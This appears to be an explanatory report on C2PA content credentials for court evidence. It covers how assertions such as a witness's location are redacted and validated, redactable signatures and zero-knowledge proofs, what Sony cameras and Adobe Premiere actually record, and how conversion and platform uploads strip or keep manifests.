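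2. It starts a new manifest with the phone's file as the parentOf ingredient. If the sound and picture stay the same, this must be an update manifest. If the editor also blurs or cuts something, the program writes a standard manifest.
3. It deletes the assertion from its copy of the phone's manifest, or keeps the labelled container and replaces the contents with zeros and a fixed code that marks a redaction.
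4. It adds the assertion's address to a list called redacted_assertions in the new claim.
5. It adds a c2pa.redacted action with the same address and a reason.
6. It signs the new claim.

In shortened form, the last two entries look like this:

```
"redacted_assertions": [ ".../c2pa.assertions/c2pa.metadata" ]

{
  "action": "c2pa.redacted",
  "reason": "c2pa.PII.present",
  "parameters": { "redacted": ".../c2pa.assertions/c2pa.metadata" }
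}
```

"PII" stands for personally identifiable information. *Redaction*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for developers who use its open-source library, lists three other standard reasons: invalid data, trade secrets and government confidentiality. The codes are broad. "PII" would cover both a protected witness and a detective who didn't want to reveal where he was, and the code doesn't show who approved the removal.

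The reason for a redaction may also be missing, because C2PA version 2.3 requires the entry in redacted_assertions but only "strongly" recommends the c2pa.redacted action. Even without the action, the address in the entry shows what kind of statement was removed, because it ends in a label such as c2pa.metadata. C2PA expects people and software to use this label to judge whether the removal was acceptable. The redaction rules don't require the original signer's consent.

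Deleting the whole assertion in step 3 can cause a problem in step 5. Under C2PA's validation rules, the address in a c2pa.redacted action must lead to an assertion, or the validator rejects the claim. Read literally, this rule means a program can't both delete the assertion completely and record the removal as an action. The Content Authenticity Initiative's library avoids the conflict by leaving a zero-filled placeholder, which also helps a validator distinguish deliberate removal from damage.

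The library can redact statements from several ingredients at once, and from manifests further back in the chain. If a listed address doesn't match any assertion in an ingredient, signing fails. To correct a statement, a developer redacts the old version and adds a new one in the same manifest. A reader would then see only the corrected location.

### Why the phone's signature still works

The program can erase the location assertion without breaking the phone's signature, although removing part of a signed record normally would. The phone signed its claim, which contains only a hash of the assertion, so the erasure leaves the claim unchanged.

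The redaction does change the hash of the phone's manifest as a whole. The current ingredient format therefore also stores a hash of the phone's signature. When a validator finds a redaction, it uses this second hash and takes these steps:

- It hashes the phone's signature and compares the result with the stored value.
- It checks the signature itself, along with the time-stamp and the certificate's status.
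- It checks that any container left behind for the redacted assertion has only zeros in its contents.
- It checks the remaining assertions against their hashes in the claim, except the hard binding.

The validator rejects the claim if the container still has readable contents. Validation also fails if an assertion is missing but doesn't appear in any redaction list, so nobody can delete the location without listing the redaction and leave the rest of the phone's manifest valid.

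Only the third version of the ingredient assertion, which C2PA introduced in September 2024, supports the check by signature. If an editing program used an earlier version, redacting the phone's location makes validation fail, and the police would have to choose between exposing the address and giving the court a record that does not validate.

The phone's claim also keeps the hash of the erased location. Anyone with an unredacted copy, such as a judge, can hash the original assertion in private and confirm that it is the one the phone signed. But the hash may also help someone who is looking for the witness. A square of 10 by 10 kilometres contains about 100 million points one metre apart, and an ordinary computer could hash that many guesses in minutes. The searcher would also need the exact contents of the rest of the assertion, such as the phone's model, but other parts of the file may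 reveal them.

To protect against guessing, C2PA lets a program add a salt of 16 or 32 random bytes to the assertion before hashing it. Someone who doesn't have the salt has no practical way to test guesses. But the salt is optional, and it is stored in the part of the container that describes the assertion. The redaction rules require zeros only in the contents, so a program could follow them and still leave the salt in the file. Software for protecting witnesses should erase the salt as well.

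### Statements that nobody may remove

C2PA prohibits redacting any actions assertion because it considers the list of edits essential for understanding a file's history. If an editing program recorded a 15-second cut, a later program can't remove that entry and keep a valid record. A validator must reject any claim that redacts an actions assertion. Hard bindings can't be redacted either, so the hash of the original interview remains available for comparison.

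A manifest also can't redact its own assertions. The program writing it can leave out a sensitive assertion before signing. Once the manifest is signed, only a new manifest can remove the assertion, and the new manifest records the removal.

The standard's ban on redacting actions is one of its most useful rules for a court, but it can endanger a witness. If an editor writes "bleeped the name Anna Nowak" in an action's description, the name will stay in the record for as long as the manifest exists. The description should identify the type of edit and leave out the information the edit was meant to hide.

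The claim poses a similar problem because it can include a title for the file, and changing that title breaks the signature. A recording called "Interview with Anna Nowak" may therefore reveal the witness's name even after someone has redacted every permitted assertion. The only remedy is to leave the entire manifest, including its list of edits, out of the new file.

An editor might also get around the ban by redacting an ingredient assertion, which C2PA allows. The program must then delete the manifest that the assertion points to, unless something else refers to it. Suppose an editor gave a speech generator a sample of the witness's voice, and the sample's manifest showed that someone had already altered the sample. Redacting the ingredient assertion could remove that manifest and its list of edits without redacting an actions assertion. The validation rules appear to prevent this for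 the main source recording, because c2pa.opened must link to an ingredient assertion that the validator can still find and check.

### When the record reveals what the edit hides

An editor who redacts a recording may need to redact its record as well. The phone's manifest can include a thumbnail, a small picture of the content. If the editor blurs a face in the video and copies the phone's manifest unchanged, the thumbnail may still show the face. C2PA permits programs to redact thumbnails, but some older files store them in a structure called a data box, which doesn't support redaction. C2PA replaced data boxes in version 2.2, partly for this reason.

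The location may also appear in the file's ordinary metadata, so removing it from the manifest may not be enough. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that a program may have left that metadata outside the hash. In that case, deleting the location from the metadata leaves no trace. If the hash does cover the metadata, deleting the location changes protected bytes, so the program needs a new standard manifest.

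Copies of the manifest stored elsewhere are harder to control. A watermark or fingerprint in the released video may lead to an online repository that still has the phone's complete manifest. C2PA (2024) recognises this risk in its assessment of possible harms and recommends that programs add such links only if the user opts in. It also recommends that creators be able to redact or delete manifests in repositories and decide whether others can search for their content.

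C2PA based its harms assessment on a Microsoft framework, which it adapted to cover human rights and groups such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders. The assessment describes several ways someone could misuse credentials. A government might require journalists to identify themselves through them. Investigators could search location data to find everyone who filmed in a certain area. Police could combine credentials with footage from body cameras that use facial recognition.

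C2PA mainly tries to keep sensitive information out of credentials. According to the assessment, C2PA workflows don't require any, and since version 2.0 the assertions that C2PA controls cannot include explicit personally identifiable information. C2PA also wants users to see a preview of the record before a program signs it. These measures reduce the risk, but "explicit" is a narrow term. The coordinates of a witness's home may be enough to find the witness, even without a name. The Content Authenticity Initiative uses GPS coordinates as its main example of data to redact, so it evidently expects credentials to contain them.

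C2PA has also weakened its promise of user control. In an early text of its specification, it assured creators and publishers that they would always control which details to include. In version 2.2, it only strongly encourages developers to let them control certain details. A journalist whose camera doesn't offer that control would have to rely on someone removing the details later.

Redaction removes information that the other side in a trial might use. If the police remove the location, the defence can't use it to challenge the detective's account of where the interview took place. The same problem arises in C2PA's example of a human rights organisation that removes information about the person who filmed police violence, because the officers' lawyers may want to know where that person was standing.

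The police can keep the complete recording and manifest under seal and release a redacted copy. A judge can then check the sealed material against the phone's signed hashes. Alternatively, C2PA suggests in its guidance for developers that a company could create an encrypted version of the metadata assertion under its own label, so that only people with the key can read the contents. The court would then depend on someone preserving the key, rather than on the police preserving a separate copy of the location.

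### Proving a redaction without showing the original

The public cannot check a released video against a sealed original, so researchers have looked for ways to prove that a redacted file came from a signed original without revealing the hidden part.

A redactable signature allows someone to remove parts of a signed message and produce a valid signature for the rest. One way to build it is with a Merkle tree, the same structure that C2PA uses for long videos. Suppose the phone divides the 600-second interview into one-second pieces, numbers them from zero and signs the root of the tree. An editor then cuts seconds 120 to 135, which are pieces 120 to 134. The editor publishes the other 585 pieces and four hashes from the tree:

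- one for pieces 120–127
- one for pieces 128–131
- one for pieces 132–133
- one for piece 134.

A viewer hashes the published pieces, combines the results with these four hashes and calculates the root. If it matches the signed root, the remaining 585 seconds are unchanged, and exactly 15 pieces are missing at a known position. With 32-byte hashes, the proof adds 128 bytes and doesn't reveal what the witness said in the missing pieces.

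C2PA doesn't use its trees this way. It requires the validator to report a failure if content covered by a hard binding is missing, even if all the later pieces match. The method also works only if the remaining pieces' bytes don't change, so noise reduction or conversion to a smaller file would break it.

*Information security redaction of authentic data*, from the British national standards body BSI, describes schemes with separate keys for signing, verifying and redacting. The holder of the redaction key must stay within limits that the signer set at the start. A recording app could, for instance, permit the removal of the location but not the date. This gives the signer more control than C2PA's rules, which apply the same restrictions to every file.

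For still images, *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents a redactable signature that stays valid after cropping. The camera's signature grows in proportion to the number of blocks in the picture, but the signature on the cropped version has a constant size. In earlier schemes by Johnson and colleagues, the original signature was small and constant in size, while signatures after redaction typically grew with the logarithm of the number of blocks. The earlier approach would suit a camera with little storage, and the newer one would suit a website that serves millions of cropped pictures.

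*FrameProv* (2020) applies a related idea to video by chaining frames together. The top row of pixels in each raw frame encodes a hash of the previous frame, so a viewer can check a section of the video without a separate stream of data. If someone removes a frame from the middle of that section, the chain breaks. FrameProv also includes a language for specifying edits. *Vronicle* (2021) criticises it for blindly trusting the system that processes and encodes the video, and offers verifiable provenance without that assumption. However, Vronicle does not try to keep the video confidential, so it doesn't solve the problem of a protected witness.

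Zero-knowledge proofs can cover edits that change the content as well as cuts. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Let O be the original, h its hash as signed by the camera, f the edit and P the published version. The editor proves knowledge of some O for which:

- H(O) = h
- f(O) = P.

The reader sees h, f, P and the camera's signature, but never O. If f blurs one rectangle, the proof rules out any other change, but it does not show whether the rectangle contained a bystander or a weapon.

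*ZK-IMG* (2022) uses this approach for photographs, giving the example of a news organisation hiding bystanders' faces. It also lets the organisation prove the edit before releasing the edited picture, by publishing the signed hash of the original, the hash of the edited picture and the proof. A police force could use the same method to commit to one redacted version of a recording before a trial.

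Proving an edit pixel by pixel is far more demanding for video than for a photograph. A ten-minute interview in full HD at 25 frames a second contains about 31 billion pixels, roughly 2,600 times as many as a 12-megapixel photograph. A proof system would have to process all of them, as well as the sound.

Proofs about the record are much smaller. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) starts from the problem that removing C2PA assertions can weaken the record as evidence, and replaces complete removal with a limited disclosure. In its proof of concept, the hidden value is a photograph's location. If (x, y) is the recorded position and (a, b) a public reference point, the proof establishes that

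(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r²

without revealing x or y. The same calculation can compare image fingerprints, because it measures the distance between two lists of numbers.

For the interview, the police could prove that the phone recorded a position within five kilometres of the town hall. A radius r of 50 kilometres would protect the witness but hardly test the detective's account, while a radius of 50 metres would practically give away the address. The proof depends on the location that the phone recorded, so a false GPS reading would produce an equally valid proof.

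## What cameras, phones and editing programs record in practice

The C2PA standard lets an editing program record a cut to the nearest frame, but this helps a court only if the program does record it. As of December 2026, the best-documented route for a signed video is from a Sony camera to Adobe Premiere, a widely used video editor. The camera signs the recording with a credential that identifies the camera, and Premiere can carry that credential into the edited file. Adobe does not promise in its documentation that the file will also list cuts, effects or changes of speed.

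The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration that followed a clip from filming to playback. Elliot Marris of Sony filmed the clip on the PXW-Z300, a camcorder for news crews. Francis Crossman of Adobe edited it in Premiere, and Kenneth Warmuth of the German broadcaster WDR showed it in a web player that displays credentials. The demonstration shows that products from different organisations can pass a credential along, at least when their own staff arrange the test.

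### Video cameras

In July 2025, Sony announced the PXW-Z300, the first camcorder to embed digital signatures in its video files, according to PetaPixel's *Sony's PXW-Z300 Camcorder Is World's First to Support Content Authenticity* (2025). That October, Sony (2025) launched a service for checking videos and extended signing to four other cameras. The list had grown to nine models by March 2026.

The signature is optional and, for video, requires a one-year licence, which for the Z300 is available only in some regions, as ProVideo Coalition reported. Sony's *Digital Signature Function* (2024) explains that setting up a camera also involves importing a certificate and getting the date and time from a server. Sony provides a free default certificate but does not guarantee that the resulting C2PA signature will be valid. For a valid signature, it tells users to get a certificate equivalent to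 one on a trust list. If two identical cameras with different certificates signed recordings of the same interview, a validator might therefore trust only one of them.

The camera's first entry is c2pa.created, for which digitalCapture is the natural source type. In an example in PetaPixel's *Sony’s Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026), Sony's website also confirms the camera's signature and shows its serial number, its model (FX3) and the lens used (70–200mm). A serial number could help a court link a recording to one camera in a police store, but not to the officer who used it.

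Some Sony cameras also record depth information, which the website uses to check that the camera filmed a real scene rather than a screen. The Z300 does not support this, so its signature alone cannot rule out a recording of a monitor. Sony adds its own type of signature alongside the C2PA signature, so a court that wants the extra checks may have to rely on Sony's software as well as an independent validator.

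Newsshooter reports that the video service accepts only MP4 files with a bitrate of up to 222 megabits per second, and no 8K, slow-motion or quick-motion footage. But according to PetaPixel, the Z300 records mainly in MXF, a professional video format, and uses MP4 for proxies, which are smaller copies for previewing and rough editing. The service might therefore be able to check a news crew's proxy but not the full-quality recording.

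The detective in the interview case could not use Sony's service to verify video at all, because Sony restricts video verification to news organisations. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, but only for still images. The verification reports they receive can include a summary of edits. According to *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony's page for these customers, their signing licence does not cover video either.

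A Sony feature lets news organisations extract the part they need from a long video and verify it while keeping its signatures, whereas an ordinary cut makes the file's hash fail. Sony does not explain in its announcement how the method works, or whether the extract contains a c2pa.trimmed entry or the length of the original. If a party presents such an extract in court, the other side should ask for the entry and the original length, because verifying a 30-second extract would not show what the camera recorded before and after it.

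Other manufacturers offer less for video or have published less about it. Stout reports that Leica builds C2PA signing into several cameras and that Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026, but does not say whether either covers video. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have not released a product. Templado (2026) reported in *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* that the Caim 1, a camera with a built-in security chip for verifying photographs and footage, was still in development in November 2026.

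### The BBC's trial

BBC Research & Development tested a pre-release Z300 in 2025 as part of a project with other broadcasters and technology companies. Parnall and Halford (2025), who work there, describe a demonstration in which the team filmed Marc Cieslak, the AI correspondent of BBC News, with the camera and used Runway's AI model Aleph to combine the real footage with generated backgrounds. The credentials were meant to show viewers that someone had modified real footage.

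The project also produced an open-source "stamping" tool, which signs a file with a news organisation's certificate on publication. A viewer can then check who published the video, and the camera's signature can show where the footage came from. TVBEurope's *Power to the people* describes this arrangement as protecting integrity "irrespective of whatever happens in the newsroom in between".

Signing a file only at capture and at publication suits a broadcaster, which asks the public to trust its name, but a court often needs to know exactly what happened in between. If a newsroom shortened an interview answer and then signed the result, the two signatures would identify the camera and the publisher, but the credentials would show the cut only if a program in the newsroom had recorded it.

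The trial also tested a new camera under favourable conditions. Parnall and Halford acknowledge that parts of the system still need development and that fitting credentials into news production at scale is complex.

### Processing inside the camera

A camera changes the picture before saving it. It may reduce noise, shift and crop each frame to steady the video, or enlarge the middle of the picture for digital zoom. This normally happens before the camera computes the hash, so it causes no mismatch, and the signature protects the processed version.

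The standard provides only a rough way to declare such processing at capture. Besides digitalCapture, there is a code called computationalCapture, which the open-source credentials library's documentation on Docs.rs defines as a capture in which the device automatically merges several frames into one, using signal processing or non-generative AI. A phone's night photograph fits this definition well, but stabilised video does not, because the camera can move and crop each frame without merging any. A camera could add a c2pa.enhanced action for noise reduction, but the standard does not require this.

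Sony mentions no entry for stabilisation, noise reduction or zoom in its launch announcement. The Z300 has a digital extender that enlarges the picture, but it is unconfirmed whether the manifest records its use. The camera also uses AI to recognise and follow people for focusing, which adds nothing to the picture.

AI zoom is more serious if the model adds detail the camera didn't capture, such as the shape of an object in someone's hand. The definition of computationalCapture excludes generative AI, so an accurate record would need one of the generative codes. It is also unconfirmed whether any video camera or phone applies this rule to zoomed video.

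Credentials can also omit changes that a device makes to sound. Many recorders automatically raise quiet passages, which can make a whisper almost as loud as ordinary speech. A credential that contains only c2pa.created and digitalCapture would not show this adjustment, so if the tone of a threat matters in a trial, an audio examiner should look up the recorder's settings and test a recorder of the same model.

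### Phones, capture apps and body-worn cameras

Google brought credentials to ordinary phone users with the Pixel 10. *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), by Irdeto, a company that sells media security technology, describes the feature for photos. Support for video or sound in the phone's own apps is unconfirmed, as is support in other manufacturers' camera and voice-recording apps. The standard allows the detective's signed interview, but a police officer's phone may not produce one.

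A dedicated app is an older solution. In late 2013, the human rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, released InformaCam. It gathered metadata, tracked the integrity of images, and signed media captured with it. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) describes how the app became ProofMode and how many similar "controlled capture" tools followed. These tools are meant for people such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders, who may have to film with whatever phone they own.

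These apps are limited because the user has to open one before filming. A witness who grabs a phone during an assault will probably use the ordinary camera app. Importing the video into a signing app an hour later could protect it from then on, but could not show that nobody had edited it during that hour.

Surveillance cameras are getting a separate system, the Media Signing Add-on from ONVIF, an organisation whose standards let security products from different manufacturers work together. *ONVIF media signing add-on for IP security products* reports that ONVIF announced a release candidate, or nearly final version, in September 2026. Courts are therefore unlikely to see the add-on in most surveillance footage yet.

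Body-worn cameras may also have their own signing methods, and no manufacturer is confirmed to support C2PA. A C2PA validator looks for a C2PA manifest, but a recording without one may still have a valid signature of another type. An expert checking a file should therefore ask the manufacturer for its own checking software and for the records of the system that stored the footage.

### Live video

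A camera cannot hash the recording of an entire hearing until the hearing ends, but live viewers need to check the stream as they watch. The signer therefore has to protect the stream in short segments. C2PA version 2.3 added a way to do this, which Irdeto describes as a long-awaited protocol for signing live and broadcast media.

If each segment only had its own signature, someone could remove one segment and all the others would still pass the signature check. To detect the cut, the player also needs reliable information about the segments' order. For example, if each segment has a signed number, the player can detect a gap when number 58 follows number 56.

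It also matters when the signing happens. Suppose a court streams a hearing with a ten-second delay so that a clerk can mute the name of a protected witness. If the computer signs the stream after the muting, every segment is valid and no signature covers the original sound. The computer could record the muting as an action with its clock time, but if it didn't, viewers' validators would not detect the omission.

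In September 2025, Parnall and Halford said they still hoped to make credentials work for live video. WDR's player can show credentials in HLS, a common streaming format that divides video into segments, but in the demonstration it played a finished clip. Routine use by broadcasters is unconfirmed, and some transmission systems have no room for the data. Broadcasters in Japan cannot carry credentials over the air, according to Kodera's (2026) report on a provenance conference in Tokyo.

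### Adobe Premiere and Media Encoder

Adobe has published more about credentials in its video software than the makers of most editing programs have about theirs. Its guide, last updated on 9 September 2026, covers Premiere and Media Encoder, a companion program that converts and exports files.

Premiere can check files for credentials when an editor imports them, if the editor has turned on that setting. The editor can also scan a file later from the list of project files, where a column shows the result. Someone who receives the detective's recording would learn from this that a credential exists, but not much about its contents. *Now in Beta* (Crossman, 2025) introduced the new export options in November 2025, and a colleague of Crossman's acknowledged in the replies that Premiere could display only "a very limited portion" of the information.

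Adobe directs users to upload the exported file to Inspect, its online tool, to read the rest. A police force may not want to upload a confidential interview. It could instead read the manifest on its own computer with the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source tools.

Both programs can export credentials in these formats:

- video: MP4, QuickTime MOV and AVI
- audio: WAV and MP3
- images: JPEG, PNG and TIFF.

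An editor can therefore export only the sound of an interview and still include a credential. The Z300 and other professional cameras use MXF. A user asked about that format under Crossman's post in March 2026, but Adobe's list still did not include it in September.

Adobe automatically includes a credential when the edited sequence contains at least one asset that Adobe's AI generated, such as a clip from its video generator. For other exports, according to Crossman, the editor chooses in the export window whether to include one. In the guide, Adobe does not extend the automatic rule to voice clips from other companies, or specify whether using Enhance Speech, a Premiere feature for cleaning up recorded voices, would trigger it.

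An editor could cut 15 seconds from the 600-second interview, reduce the noise and export the result without adding a credential. Adobe's description does not suggest that Premiere would require one. If the editor also added two seconds of AI-generated background to the opening title, the export would receive a credential automatically. The rule is designed to identify AI-generated media, so an ordinary cut that changes the meaning of an answer can go unrecorded.

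#### What the export contains

The editor can attach a verified name, links to social media accounts and a request that AI companies not use the file for training. According to Crossman's post, Adobe verified names through LinkedIn at that time. Adobe's *Take Control of Your Video Attribution with Content Credentials at Export* (2026), which introduced the option in Media Encoder 26.2, lists the same three types of information under what the program adds to a video.

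A name can be useful evidence of who exported a file, or at least of whose Adobe account someone used. But Media Encoder loads the preferences when it starts and keeps them until the user refreshes them. An editor who changes the settings online and forgets to refresh them in the program could export a file with outdated details. The program shows the selected details in a summary, so a careful editor can notice the mistake.

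Premiere also carries over the credentials of source files. In the demonstration with the Z300, it kept the camera's credential during the edit and included the credentials of all source files in the export. An Adobe employee explained in *Content Credentials in Premiere* (2025), a discussion on Adobe's forum, that this happens whether the editor uses all or part of an asset.

This helps an investigator learn which signed recordings went into a video and then ask for the originals. It does not show how much of each recording the editor used. An export with 20 seconds of the detective's interview can contain the same phone credential as one with 585 seconds.

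Material without credentials is harder to trace. A participant in the forum discussion asked what would happen if someone added sound from an AI platform that does not support credentials, and whether an editor could describe that sound by hand. The Adobe representative did not answer directly but asked what information users would like to preserve or add. A court should therefore not assume that the source credentials in a Premiere export account for everything in it.

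#### Cuts, effects and changes of speed

Adobe's published descriptions do not establish that Premiere lists individual edits. Adobe explains in its export instructions that a credential can show whether someone edited the content "using tools like Adobe Premiere", but a general c2pa.edited entry could convey that. Adobe's documents do not mention an entry for each cut, an effect's settings or a clip's new speed, and no known published sample manifest from Premiere shows whether the program records these details.

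The missing information could be important because Premiere has many features that change speech. Its help pages include instructions for removing every passage by one speaker, muting or bleeping words in bulk, changing a clip's speed and separating speakers who talk over each other. Another feature, Morph Cut, smooths over the visible jump where an editor has joined two parts of a shot, so an interview may look continuous even though an answer has been cut from the middle. A court could not confirm from the documentation that any of these edits would leave its own entry.

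The standard would allow such entries, and documentation for photographs shows how detailed they can be. In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes a newspaper editor who crops a photo and darkens its edges, and expects the manifest to contain an action for each change. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* includes a more detailed example, which records the name of an Adobe contrast setting and its value, 26. A video editing program could store the strength of a noise filter in the same way.

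An examiner can test a particular version of Premiere with a short signed recording. The test needs four exports with credentials turned on:

1. the complete recording without edits
2. the recording with a five-second cut
3. the recording with noise reduction
4. the recording at half speed.

The examiner then reads the full manifests and compares their lists of actions. If the lists differ only in times and identifiers, that software version does not distinguish between these edits. If the second list has an entry for the cut, the examiner should check whether it gives a position and, if so, on which timeline. The test should use the same software version and export settings as the disputed file, because Adobe changed these features several times between 2025 and 2026.

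### Other editing programs and AI generators

Support for writing credentials is unconfirmed in DaVinci Resolve, Avid Media Composer, Final Cut Pro, Adobe Audition, other audio editors and the editing functions in phone galleries. These programs may or may not have it, so a lawyer who receives a file from one of them should not draw any conclusion from a missing credential until someone has checked that version of the program.

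Audio editors matter particularly in court cases because an examiner may clean a recording in one program and combine it with the video in another. If the first program drops the phone's credential, the second cannot carry it over. Premiere supports content credentials in WAV and MP3 files, so these formats do not prevent audio editors from keeping them.

Sony's phone app for transferring photos can keep a camera's signature on an edited still image, according to Sony's *Digital signature function*. The user must first save the image in the app's own folder, and can then only crop, rotate or level it, or edit its metadata. The app does not offer this for video. These few changes are easier to record reliably than everything an editor might do in Premiere.

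C2PA expects AI generators to mark their output as trainedAlgorithmicMedia. It is unconfirmed which voice and video generators do this consistently, and the BBC's article does not say whether Runway's model wrote a credential in the trial. A generator's credential, even a perfect one, covers only the clip as first produced. If an editor puts a generated sentence into the interview, the editing program still has to record where it was inserted.

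C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That is a large number for a voluntary standard, but it includes photos and other media and does not indicate how many products list edits. For recordings, the confirmed facts are much more modest:

| Product | Media it can sign | Confirmed information | Record of individual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
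| Sony cameras with a video licence | MP4 video, within limits | Camera model, serial number and capture details; depth data on some models | Unconfirmed for Sony's trim function |
| Google Pixel 10 | Photos | Provenance of the photo | Unconfirmed for video and sound |
| Stamping tool from the BBC's trial | Finished news media | Signature of the publisher | Unconfirmed |
| Adobe Premiere and Media Encoder | Video, audio and images in eight formats | Credentials of source files; optional name, accounts and AI-training preference | Not documented for cuts, effects or speed |
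| Resolve, Avid, Final Cut and Audition | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AI voice and video generators | Depends on the product | An AI source type, if the product follows C2PA's guidance | Placement in another recording is up to the editing program |

### The open-source toolkit

Developers can add support for content credentials to an audio or video editor with the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source library, which is written in Rust and has a C interface that other programs can use. The library's default settings and predefined names can affect what a manifest contains.

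Version 0.79.4 has 17 ready-made action names. Six describe changes that developers would mostly associate with pictures: colour adjustment, cropping, drawing, filtering, orientation and resizing. Speed changes, trimming, dubbing and enhancement have no ready-made names, so developers have to type those by hand.

The toolkit has changed quickly, and the count of 17 may not match the list in a later release, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.90.16*. To explain why a program wrote c2pa.edited for a cut, an expert should find out whether the program used this toolkit and, if so, which version. The toolkit makes this easier by adding its version number to the information about the program by default.

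One default setting has greater consequences for a court. Unless a developer changes it, the toolkit treats only the hard binding as a created assertion and all other assertions as gathered, so the signer does not vouch for them. A program could therefore list every cut correctly, yet present the list as information from elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative tells developers to mark assertions such as actions as created when they are attributable to the signer. The necessary setting is short:

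```
"builder": {
  "created_assertion_labels": [ "c2pa.actions" ]
}
```

Another setting controls the flag that marks the list of edits as complete. In the sample settings in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1*, the line that would set this flag to true is inactive. This is sensible, since a developer should not promise completeness just by copying a sample. But someone then has to decide whether the program tracks every edit, including those that plug-ins make.

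The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA Rust library* says the toolkit implements a subset of the C2PA specification, so a product can use it correctly and still lack features that C2PA has already defined. The toolkit is still in beta, and its developers plan for changes that are incompatible with older versions.

### The conformance programme

C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that write or check credentials. It assesses whether they follow the specification and meet security requirements, such as protecting the secret key. A product that passes can get a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and validators can then give its manifests the top grade, Trusted.

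The conformance programme's usefulness for edit lists depends on what the specification requires, and the specification requires only a name for a cut or a noise filter. Whether the programme sets a stricter rule is unconfirmed. If it does not, a product could pass and still write the vaguest valid list for the shortened interview.

Even if an editing program has passed, a lawyer should therefore ask its manufacturer for a sample manifest made with the same version from a file with known cuts. If the manufacturer cannot supply one, an examiner can produce one with the four-export test.

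## What survives export, conversion and upload

Suppose the editor's program recorded all three changes to the detective's interview: the cut, the noise reduction and the AI phrase. The exported 585-second file then has a complete list of edits. But the court may receive a different copy, one that someone opened in another program, compressed for a phone or downloaded from YouTube. Each of these steps can separate the list from the recording, with one of four outcomes:

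| Outcome | What an examiner finds in the copy | What happens to the edit list |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and extended | A new manifest that matches the file, with the earlier manifests behind it | It stays readable, and a new list covers the later changes |
| Kept but mismatched | The old manifest, whose hash no longer matches the file | It stays readable and signed, but describes an earlier version |
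| Stripped | No manifest | It is missing from the copy |
| Kept but not shown | No manifest, although the platform still has the data | Only the platform can read it |

Most published tests of conversion and upload found files whose manifests had been removed. These tests used AI-generated clips because they were mainly meant to check whether viewers would see an AI label. No known test has followed an edited camera recording with a detailed edit list through several platforms. The results are still useful for the interview, since software that discards a manifest from an AI clip will probably discard one from a camera recording too.

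### Export from a second editing program

If a news producer opens the 585-second interview in a program that supports the standard and shortens it to 60 seconds, the program should add its own manifest and keep the two earlier ones. The first editor's list remains intact, but its times refer to the 585-second version. To find the AI phrase in the new file, a reader also needs the positions of the producer's cuts. If the producer's program records only c2pa.edited, the reader will know that the interview contained an AI phrase but not whether the 60-second version includes it.

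A program that doesn't support content credentials normally builds a new file from the sound and picture and leaves out the manifest. Simpler software can keep the manifest but cause a hash mismatch. For example, a program that changes only a video's title may copy every box it doesn't recognise, including the one with the manifest. If the hash covers the title, validation fails even though the sound and picture are the same. An examiner who sees a mismatch should still read the old edit list, then find out what changed after signing.

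### Conversion and messaging apps

FFmpeg is a free command-line program for converting sound and video, and many other converters rely on it. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports a small FFmpeg test on three clips from the AI video generator Seedance and one from FLUX.3. The testers re-encoded the clips at two quality levels and also remuxed them, which means moving the same compressed sound and picture into a new container. None of the four clips had a verifiable manifest afterwards, even when the testers told FFmpeg to copy the metadata.

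Remuxing can leave every word and frame unchanged, but it removed the whole record from all four clips. That is a tiny sample, but the cause is probably mechanical, since FFmpeg's copying option applies to ordinary tags, such as a title, and a manifest is not one of them. Labels that follow GB 45438, a Chinese standard for marking AI-generated content, do use such tags, and they survived in all three clips per vendor when the testers turned the option on.

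An expert who converts a file so that it plays in a courtroom could accidentally destroy its edit list. The safe order is to store the file as received, compute its hash, and then convert only a duplicate.

It is unconfirmed which messaging apps preserve credentials. An app that compresses a video before sending it creates a new file, so the manifest is lost unless the app supports the standard. An app that sends the video as an unchanged attachment preserves the manifest. If the sender still has the original file, an examiner can compare its hash with that of the received file to find out whether the app changed the video.

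### Upload to a platform

Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source* explains that platforms create new files from uploaded videos, rather than just deleting the metadata. The new files may share some attributes with the uploads. To keep the interview's edit list, a platform would have to carry over the old manifests and sign a new one for the new file.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The reporters checked that the clip had a content credential and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credential or let users read it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that users had to open.

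*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run on 21 September 2026. The researchers made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, in 59 uploads. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of their origin.

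The researchers then downloaded copies where the platforms allowed it, which excluded images on Instagram and videos on X. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently added signals from its own AI label, including C2PA data, and some YouTube copies also contained C2PA data. A video from TikTok may therefore have a credential that describes only TikTok's label. An examiner should check who signed the credential and when before treating it as a record of the detective's edits.

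#### What the platforms read and label

The table combines the policies that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded in August 2026 with their upload results. The information about LinkedIn comes from IPTC and from Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Both examined AI labels in March 2026.

| Platform | What creators must disclose | Signals the platform uses | AI uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
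| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Its own AI tools, C2PA data and an internal detection system | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or significantly edited | Its own AI effects and C2PA data | 10 of 17 |
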